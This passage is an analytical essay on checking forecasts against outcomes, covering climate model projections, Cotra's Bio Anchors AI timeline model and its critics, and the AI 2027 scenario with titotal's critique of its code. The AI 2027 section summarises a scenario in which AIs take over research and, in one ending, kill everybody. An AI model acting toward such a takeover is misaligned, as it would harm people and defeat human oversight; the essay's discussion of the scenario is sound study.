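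The auditors also thought the reports had broken the rule against political influence, citing a heading on the title pages that described the work as meant to "support" the listing decision. Amstrup and colleagues answered that the Geological Survey was strictly independent of that decision. The heading is weak evidence of bias. The auditors disclosed that they became interested in the subject when the State of Alaska paid them $9,998 to assess the forecasts, though nobody funded the later paper. Neither the heading nor the payment is much help in judging how many bears there will be. The forecasts are for 45, 75 and 100 years after 2000, so nobody can check them against results before 2045.

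### Scoring the climate projections

Climate projections have been made for long enough that their accuracy can be checked. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 onwards with the warming observed up to 2017, or up to the projection's last year if that came sooner. Ten matched the observations within the margin of uncertainty, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

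Climate projections are conditional forecasts of what will happen if certain inputs take certain values. The main input is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. It depends on future emissions, and therefore on economic growth, technology and politics, which climate scientists don't claim to predict. A model with perfect physics will still project too much warming if the carbon dioxide levels fed into it are too high.

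Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming the model implies as carbon dioxide doubles. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

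Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score against a forecast of "no change", where 1 is perfect. All 17 projections beat that baseline on their central estimates, with or without corrected inputs, and the average score was 0.69 either way. The projection in the IPCC report that Green and Armstrong had audited scored 0.56 for 2007 to 2017. The researchers left it out of the 17 because ten years is too short for firm conclusions. Still, the "no change" forecast that Green and Armstrong had recommended has so far done worse than the IPCC projection.

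This baseline is easy to beat when the world is warming. The blog post *Time series forecasting for global temperature* argues that a complicated model is not ready for forecasting until it consistently beats simple rivals, including a straight trend line. Its author partly agreed with Green and Armstrong, and doubted the climate models because warming had slowed after 1998. Hausfather and colleagues did not test a trend line, which would probably have done badly against the models of the early 1970s, since people then thought the world had been cooling for decades. A line fitted to the warming of the 1970s and 1980s would have been a much stronger rival for the later models.

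The same post suggests why the "no change" baseline can be hard to beat for currencies but lose for the climate. In financial markets, competition makes successful strategies stop working. If traders could see that the dollar would rise next month, they would buy it now, which would raise its price immediately. Competition does not remove the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate. Many of the studies behind Green and Armstrong's advice to stay close to "no change" used economic and business data, which may be the wrong reference class for a physical system.

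### Wrong inputs and wrong structure

The best-known miss came from a 1988 paper by James Hansen's team at NASA, which projected temperatures under three scenarios for emissions. The team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". It overestimated the warming that followed by about 54 percent. But its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes old refrigerants. If warming is proportional to forcing, the remaining error is

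1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

or about 21 percent too much warming for each unit of forcing, which is within the margin of uncertainty. More than half of the excess therefore came from the inputs.

The skill scores of four projections show the ways in which inputs and structure can combine:

| Projection | Temperature alone | Inputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sawyer (1972) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen's Scenario B (1988) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
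| Mitchell (1970) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider (1971) | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Mitchell's model was much too sensitive to forcing, but its temperatures came out right because he also assumed too little forcing. It ranks first in the first column, with Hansen's well below it. Several other models of the 1970s had milder versions of these two errors. They warmed too fast because they left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, and they had too little forcing because they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Correcting the inputs raised the scores of eight of the 17 projections, lowered eight and left Sawyer's the same, so the average hardly moved.

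Rasool and Schneider's model had a structural fault. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Schmidt traces its low warming mainly to two omissions in how it treated the upper atmosphere and water vapour. Schneider found the problem in 1975 by examining the model, when there were only four years of temperatures to check against and long before anyone could have found it in the record. He helped publish a far more accurate calculation in 1981.

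The correction is unreliable when forcing levels off. Hansen's Scenario C, which assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, fails the corrected test, while Scenarios A and B pass, even though all three come from the same model and should show roughly the same response. The method assumes that temperature rises in step with forcing, but after forcing stops growing, the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases.

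Critics also suspect that correcting the inputs is a way of excusing failure. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, replied to Schmidt's post by reposting a comment he had written in 2008. He didn't blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but thought one should grade the scenario closest to what happened. He considered both A and B close enough on carbon dioxide, and both had run too warm. Pielke knew that the other gases were further off but thought they mattered much less. The 27 percent gap in Scenario B's total forcing suggests that they mattered a good deal. His assessment is still right for anyone who used Scenario B to plan for a particular temperature, because they would have planned for too much warming whatever the cause.

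Schmidt is also a co-author of the 2020 study and works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, so he had a stake in the result. But he and his colleagues published their data and code, and they applied the same correction to the successes as to the failures. After the correction, Mitchell's projection no longer counted as a success. Meese and Rogoff's test likewise ruled out bad inputs as an explanation for failure, and the exchange-rate models still failed.

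Both tests needed more than a list of hits and misses. Hausfather and colleagues had to recover each model's inputs from old formulas, tables and graphs. Suppose the economist arrived at 2032 by assuming that spending on chips would double every two years. Spending then grows half as fast, and 2032 passes with people still doing most office work. If she published her spreadsheet, anyone can enter the real spending and see whether it still gives 2032. From the date alone, nobody can tell whether a single parameter was wrong or the model was bad.

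## The Bio Anchors report: dismissed by its kind, wrong in one parameter

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the spreadsheet behind her forecast of when somebody would build transformative AI (TAI). She defined TAI as software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. If people used it wherever it was profitable, the world economy would grow about ten times as fast, at 20 or 30 percent a year. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to afford that much. Yudkowsky attacked Bio Anchors a year later, partly because earlier forecasts of the same kind had failed. Other critics examined the inputs, and one turned out to be badly wrong.

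### From a brain to a date

Cotra began with the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. She estimated that it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, per second. The neural networks of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains, so she guessed that a transformative one would need to do ten times as many operations per second. A network of the usual design that did 10¹⁶ operations per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

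Most of the cost lies in training the network. Cotra estimated it as

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

Here F is the number of operations the network does per second of running time. H is the horizon length, the number of those seconds it must run to get useful feedback on one attempt at a task. The last term is the number of attempts it needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. K and α are constants estimated from earlier research. Her central values imply about 10¹³ attempts. With a horizon of 100 seconds, training would take roughly 10¹⁶ × 100 × 10¹³, or 10³¹ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

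The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to do scientific research might have to work for months before anybody can tell whether it did well. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, which moves the median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. She therefore split this estimate into three, added three other biological comparisons, and gave each a weight:

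| Comparison | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a brain computes while growing up, adjusted for less efficient human designs | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to a quarter of an hour | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
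| Everything all animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

Next Cotra estimated how much computation people could buy. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and its cost to double about every two years after that. She also expected a dollar to buy twice as much computation every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. All three trends would eventually level off. Researchers often combine them into a single measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient methods.

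The chance that somebody can train transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that the requirement has fallen below what they can afford. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the results as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra thought the factors she had left out roughly cancelled out. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her conclusions at the time of the report as about 15 percent by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

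### The trick that never works

Yudkowsky (2021) replied with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with one forecaster after another over three decades.

The first forecaster, the roboticist Hans Moravec, studied the retina in a 1988 book because it was the part of the nervous system whose computations people understood best. He estimated that the whole brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. From the growth of computing power, he predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain by 2023. In about 2006, someone on the internet calculated that evolution had needed some 10⁴³ operations to produce the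 brain and concluded that AI must be a long way off. Yudkowsky also counts himself among the failures because at nineteen he thought 2020 was the most realistic date.

He then cites the writer Charles Platt's saying that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's report came out in 2020, and its median was 2050.

This track record is short. Only two of the forecasts, Moravec's and Yudkowsky's own, had come due by 2021, and both had set the date too early. Someone who knew only this would have told Cotra to make her date later. Even that would have been a mistake, since no forecast of strong AI could yet have proved too late. The four forecasters also used somewhat different methods. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain, while the 2006 estimate used the computation needed to evolve one, which led to a much later date. Platt's saying covers more forecasts,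 but some of them may prove right. The writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman AI arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and as of December 2026 he could still be right.

Yudkowsky knew that earlier failed forecasts couldn't by themselves refute Cotra's. He wrote that one may not hang an old argument's failure on a different, new one "like an inescapable iron ball", and that a bad record justifies scepticism but not invincible scepticism. He thought Moravec's failure still counted because Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. To show that, he had to examine her reasoning, so his argument from the track record depends on his criticism of her model.

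He objected to the model because the date depends on the available computing power, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Anybody can plot the first. The second is hard to measure, and he thought people knew almost nothing about the third. A brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but human engineers will use a different design. He pointed out that brains also run on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw that much power.

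Cotra accounted for growing knowledge by estimating that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this estimate against the past. By his reckoning, it implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, when deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was just beginning. If so, researchers could have matched any 2021 result using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because neural networks with many layers hardly worked in 2006.

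Near the end, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy raises a good objection: if biological estimates are no guide to the date, how can Yudkowsky know that this one is too late? Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims. The first is that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very weak evidence about when AI will arrive. The second, which comes from his own model, is that Cotra's dates are too late, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less compute and knowledge is rarely lost. Moravec's example supports only the first claim, which weakens the basis for Cotra's forecast without showing that the forecast is wrong. The second claim, that her dates are too late, now looks right.

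### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered both parts. He thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated the fit with Platt's saying. A trend line through past forecasts would have pointed to more than thirty years, and Karnofsky's own median was forty. He also did not mind the comparison with Moravec. If transformative AI came around 2060, as he then expected, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 (or 2010 to 2020, allowing for some error) would look impressive next to the common view that no such thing was coming. It would look even better if AI came sooner, as Yudkowsky expected.

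This is a fair reply to an argument from his track record, because whether Moravec's forecast was bad depends on what it is compared with. He was wrong about 2010, but someone choosing in 1988 between "around 2010" and "not for centuries" would probably have done better to believe him.

Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky was attacking an assumption that Cotra hadn't made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still finds the method useful. Cotra had estimated the cost of one expensive route to transformative AI. By the time somebody can afford that route, they will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so her date is a rough upper limit. On this reading, the new methods Yudkowsky expected don't undermine her estimate, because they would only make transformative AI arrive earlier.

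The limit holds only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level expected of a GPT-4. His guess looks too pessimistic, since later systems have gone far beyond GPT-4. But those systems also rely on newer methods, such as using more computation to reason before they answer, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described.

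Karnofsky's reading also fits the report less well than he suggested. Cotra did make the argument about cheaper routes, but she thought other obstacles might offset it, and she offered her probabilities as a rough central estimate. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, "probably by 2050" will have been true as an upper limit but not much help to someone deciding in 2020 how quickly to act.

### What the growth figures got wrong

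In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model. It added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox graded Davidson's inputs against data and projections from the research group Epoch AI. Scott Alexander used the results to review Bio Anchors itself in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

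Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. That was hard to predict in 2020, when the most expensive training run described in a published paper cost about $1 million. But they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Companies also trained their models for longer, which neither forecast had allowed for. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

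The importance of the growth rate is easy to check. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 10¹², which is roughly the gap between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and the middle of Cotra's table. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, crossing that gap takes

12 / log₁₀ g

years. Cotra and Davidson's 3.6 implies that computing power alone would grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 / 1.3), so one can also correct the algorithms and leave everything else as it was.

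| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's figures | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress accounts for between eight and nine of the ten years. The first date is earlier than Cotra's own median of 2052, at least partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gains from algorithms to run out eventually. The last date is close to the 2030 that Crox got from the full model.

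This was mostly an error in an input, like the excess methane in Hansen's Scenario B, but it was much more damaging because an error in a growth rate compounds every year. By contrast, if training took ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the forecast date would move by less than two years at her rate of growth.

Cotra's forecast hasn't strictly failed, because the world economy is not growing at 20 percent a year as of December 2026 and 2050 is more than 20 years away. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because most people who follow the subject now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so he is comparing her forecast with other forecasts. She also gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2031, so even an arrival in 2030 wouldn't contradict her, although she would score poorly. Her growth rates, however, can already be checked against more than five years of data.

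### Who found the weak input

Readers could have spotted the faulty parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress, in 2020, because Cotra had flagged it herself. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained the leading systems of 2012 to 2019. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less computation to match the 2012 system's accuracy, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months.

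Cotra then slowed this down to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been competing directly on image recognition, while nobody could yet practise on transformative AI. She said many readers would want to change this assumption, and that some might move it the other way.

The adjustment and the source both contributed to the error. If she had kept the 1.7, total growth would have been 4.7-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. Raising the 1.7 to 3 removes another five years. A careful reader could have objected to the adjustment immediately but would have had more trouble finding the fault in the source. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, and the algorithms behind the most advanced AI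 were improving faster.

The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to identifying the error. His main charge, which Alexander quotes and rejects, was that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue for decades, so that people would eventually have enough computation for any of Cotra's comparisons. So far this has not been the problem, since AI has advanced quickly without needing decades of cheaper chips. But he added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". This was the right parameter to criticize, but he concluded only that people should trust the dates less, and did not say which way they were likely to be wrong.

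Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also found that the model's structure made it overconfident, because Cotra had used a range of probabilities for the computation needed but single values for the rates at which algorithms and prices would improve. Suppose a reader in 2020 had given equal chances to algorithms improving 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold a year. The simple calculation above would then have given a one in three chance of crossing the gap by 2033. Cotra's model gave about one in ten by 2031.

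Yudkowsky deserves some credit here too. His test on the methods of 2006 targeted the same parameter and suggested that it was too low. But he took the result as another reason to reject the whole model, when changing the parameter from 1.3 to 3 would have fixed most of it. Alexander reads him as expecting a new approach to AI that no estimate of algorithmic progress could capture, and in Alexander's view none had appeared by 2026. However, Yudkowsky's prediction of an earlier date required only that deep learning pay off quickly or that somebody find something better before 2050, and the first seems to be happening.

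The people with the best records did worse than any of these critics. In 2022 a tournament on risks to humanity asked superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, about several of Cotra's inputs. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* includes a comment that compares their spending forecast, $35 million for the largest training run of 2024, with the Bio Anchors prediction of $1 billion for 2025. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model moves its date from 2050 to about 2090. Correcting her report by deferring to these proven forecasters would have made it much worse.

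The crucial number, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, is still in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, quotes three estimates for language models of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at between 16-fold and 60-fold. It measures how quickly newer models match a level of ability that older ones had already reached, and it counts improvements made after the main training run. A commenter on the forum copy of that post objected that a few unusually wasteful models produced most of the result. With even the 16-fold rate, the calculation above would cross the twelve orders of magnitude in seven years, by 2027. That is probably a misuse of the estimate, but it shows how much the date still depends on what one measures.

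### How much of it was luck

In December 2025, Yudkowsky described his critique as "clearly correct in retrospect" in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's own dates had held up better than Cotra's. In 2017, Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Soon after ChatGPT came out in 2022, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here" and that a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. He replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things.

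By that standard, Bio Anchors did better than Yudkowsky allows, and it would be hard to put all of it down to luck. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices could easily have failed, but they came out about right, while superforecasters with two more years of information were far off. She also bet that progress would be fairly smooth and would come from increases in effective compute. So far the link between computing power and AI ability has been regular enough to be useful, though Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew enough about it to forecast anything from it.

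The biological comparisons are less secure. Alexander thinks they hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the gaps between horizons are small compared with twelve orders of magnitude. The second point is wrong by his own figures. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the short-horizon requirement of 10³¹ FLOP 14 years after GPT-3 and the long-horizon requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP after 27 years. That 13-year difference is larger than the effect of the mistake about growth.

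He also rules out the shortest horizons because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours, according to METR, which tests AI systems. But METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, while Cotra's is how long a system must run during training before it gets feedback. A system trained on quick feedback might still be able to do long tasks, so METR's results don't settle which of her horizons is right.

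With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the short horizon gives 2028 and the long horizon gives 2035. The corrected model therefore gives a date near 2030 with almost any of the middle comparisons, so its agreement with current expectations is little evidence that Cotra chose the right ones.

Another worry is that a model with so many inputs can produce whatever date its user already believes. Kokotajlo recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he once went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each number to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. Somebody asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but thought that working with the model had changed his. Crox is less open to this criticism because he took his figures from Epoch's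 data and projections, though he too had to choose whose estimates to use.

Nobody can check the comparisons until somebody builds a transformative system and works out how much computation it would have taken with 2020 algorithms. Even a close match would be weak evidence for the method, because Cotra's six medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP and every number in that range is less than a factor of 100 from one of them.

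## AI 2027: a critique of the model and a running scorecard

Kokotajlo once put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He later helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast whose first predictions could be checked within months. It is a story about AI's progress from mid-2025 through 2027. At first, AI agents bungle everyday errands. By March 2027, an AI company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. AIs then take over the research and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The AIs kill everybody in one of the story's two endings.

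In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of the writers, says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working through what it would look like. The writers also published their research and the code for a model of when superhuman coders would arrive, so critics could examine the model immediately and grade the story as its dates passed.

### The story's date, the likeliest date and the median

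In a note they added in November 2025, the scenario's writers explain that 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one. The title makes it easy to read the scenario as a more confident prediction than that. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives those medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

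Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 percent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. The forecaster's best single guess is 2027, even though they think there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive in a different year.

A story can place an event earlier than either date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, and a commenter pointed out that choosing the most likely next step each time makes the whole sequence too fast. Suppose a project has two stages, and each has a 50 percent chance of taking 6 months, a 30 percent chance of taking 12 and a 20 percent chance of taking 24. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage will have the project finish in 12 months. The chance of that is 25 percent,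 but the chance of finishing in 18 months is 30 percent, because either stage could be the one that takes 12.

Kokotajlo has said the scenario was set in 2027 because that was his median forecast when the group began writing. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, the scenario will have been wrong, but readers will need the probabilities Kokotajlo and Lifland gave to grade either of them.

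### What titotal found in the code

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to dismiss the scenario and "just wait for their predictions to fail". But it kept spreading, so he read the code. He published the results in June 2025, eleven weeks after the scenario came out, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025 the best AI could do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with 80 percent reliability. The forecasters assumed that this horizon would double in 4.5 months. They gave about 40 percent of the probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

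4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

There are infinitely many doublings in that sum, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and α the share by which each doubling gets quicker, the horizon after time t is

H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where n = ln(1 − αt/T) / ln(1 − α)

This becomes infinite at t = T/α, whatever the value of H₀. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours to a year, the curve reaches that horizon in about 37 months if it starts from 15 minutes, and in about 45 months if it starts from 15 *nanoseconds*. An AI that could do practically nothing would be only eight months behind the best one of 2025. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would be more than 13 years behind.

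In his critique, titotal allowed that the curve could be defended as an approximation that only has to hold for a few years, but he wanted a reason to prefer it to other curves and found AI 2027's reasons weak. AI 2027 argued, for example, that someone who can do a week's work needs few new skills to do a year's work. He also pointed out that near the end the curve takes an AI from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, which is too little time to train a new model.

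One reader replied that an AI as capable as a person should be able to do a task of any length if it gets as much time as the person would. Another answered that such an AI couldn't also use those abilities to improve itself within days. The second reader is right about this curve, because its last doublings take almost no time.

Titotal found other faults by comparing the model with the past or with its own description. The model assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that AI was progressing about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, had estimated in the same document that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

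The second method, which the authors preferred, was supposed to use scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The write-up fits a curve to past scores and estimates that AI will match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation never used this result. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

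The website also showed a graph of time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder, with a caption stating that each doubling gets 15 percent easier. The model used 10 percent, and no version of it had produced the curve. Alexander had nevertheless presented the curve as the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted a new result plotted on it as weak evidence for the forecast.

To show how little the measurements constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, without endorsing any. The table shows when each curve reaches the thresholds for a superhuman coder set by Jurkovic (tasks of a month and a half) and Lifland (tasks of ten years).

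| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20 percent quicker | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
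| Growth that levels off | never | never |

METR had only 11 data points at the time, so a forecaster could make almost any date look like an extrapolation. The critique undercut the model's support for 2027 without showing that the date was wrong, and some of titotal's own curves reach the threshold by then.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in the comments on the post. They gave titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, and apologised for the graph. They also agreed that they should have explained that their dates for RE-Bench included manual adjustments.

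The AI 2027 forecasters kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland thought the chance would still be over 10 percent without the superexponential curve. He defended adjusting estimates by intuition, because nobody has data on many of the things that matter, and called the model the "least bad" one available. He first doubted that the critique would move his median much, but later added that it might. By July 2025 he had moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

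Some readers thought this defence conceded too much. One complained that the authors seemed to have chosen parameters to match their intuitions, and might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Another thought this was to be expected, since the calculations were a check that the authors' wider view of AI did not contradict known trends. Lifland accepted that so many adjustable parameters were a reason for distrust, but said the modelling had also changed the authors' minds. Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 largely because of it.

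If the dates came mainly from the authors' judgment, a fault in the code removes only part of the support for them. Readers can't inspect that judgment, so they have to rely on how good it has been in the past. Hanson made the same point about arguments whose authors leave out their main reasons. The critique of the model made the track record more relevant, because it showed that most of the forecast did not come from the published model.

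titotal's strongest objection was to people making life decisions on the basis of a shoddy model. A reader who works on AI governance praised the technical criticism but rejected this conclusion. People who ignore AI are also betting on a forecast, usually an unstated one, and saving more money or moving into safety work is a reasonable hedge even if AGI takes decades. This reader thought a flawed model could still help someone compare plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that much of the dispute comes down to how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too much.

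Both replies are fair, within limits. A rough model can show which assumptions matter, and this one showed that the shape of the curve mattered enormously. But it is much less useful for estimating whether the chance of superhuman coders by 2027 is 10 or 40 percent, which someone deciding whether to leave university may need to know.

### Grading the story

An early check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in autumn 2025 that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. The scenario had been published only five months before the end of August, so five months of predicted progress took six, which is about 83 percent of the predicted pace. The post also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to check.

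In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the first year of their own scenario. They gave each measurable prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are keeping pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, after about six months, so on this measure events moved roughly a third as fast.

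AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They thought most of the story's descriptions, such as agents that were impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

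The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave between 58 and 66 percent. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, though the authors considered this a worse measure. They published the spreadsheet, so readers can choose their own weights. One critic objected that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average, while by the authors' own estimate the help AI gave to researchers was only 17 percent of the predicted amount. The scenario's events in 2027 depend more on that help than on revenue.

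If events moved at 65 percent of the story's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months. AI's takeoff would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The same measurements of time horizons made this prediction either a success or a clear miss, depending on which curve counted as the forecast. Time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's timing, but at only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty graph. After ten months, for example, AI would have reached the level that the model's run reached after 10.4 months and the graph reached after 6.6.

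Anyone who took the graph at face value has a good case for using 0.66, because that graph is what the forecasters showed the public. The 1.04 is the fairer test of the model, although the forecasters chose that run after they knew about the mistake. Neither grade is much evidence about the curve's later course. titotal had fitted two curves to METR's data that were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. Progress was about equally likely to be on schedule in early 2026 under either curve.

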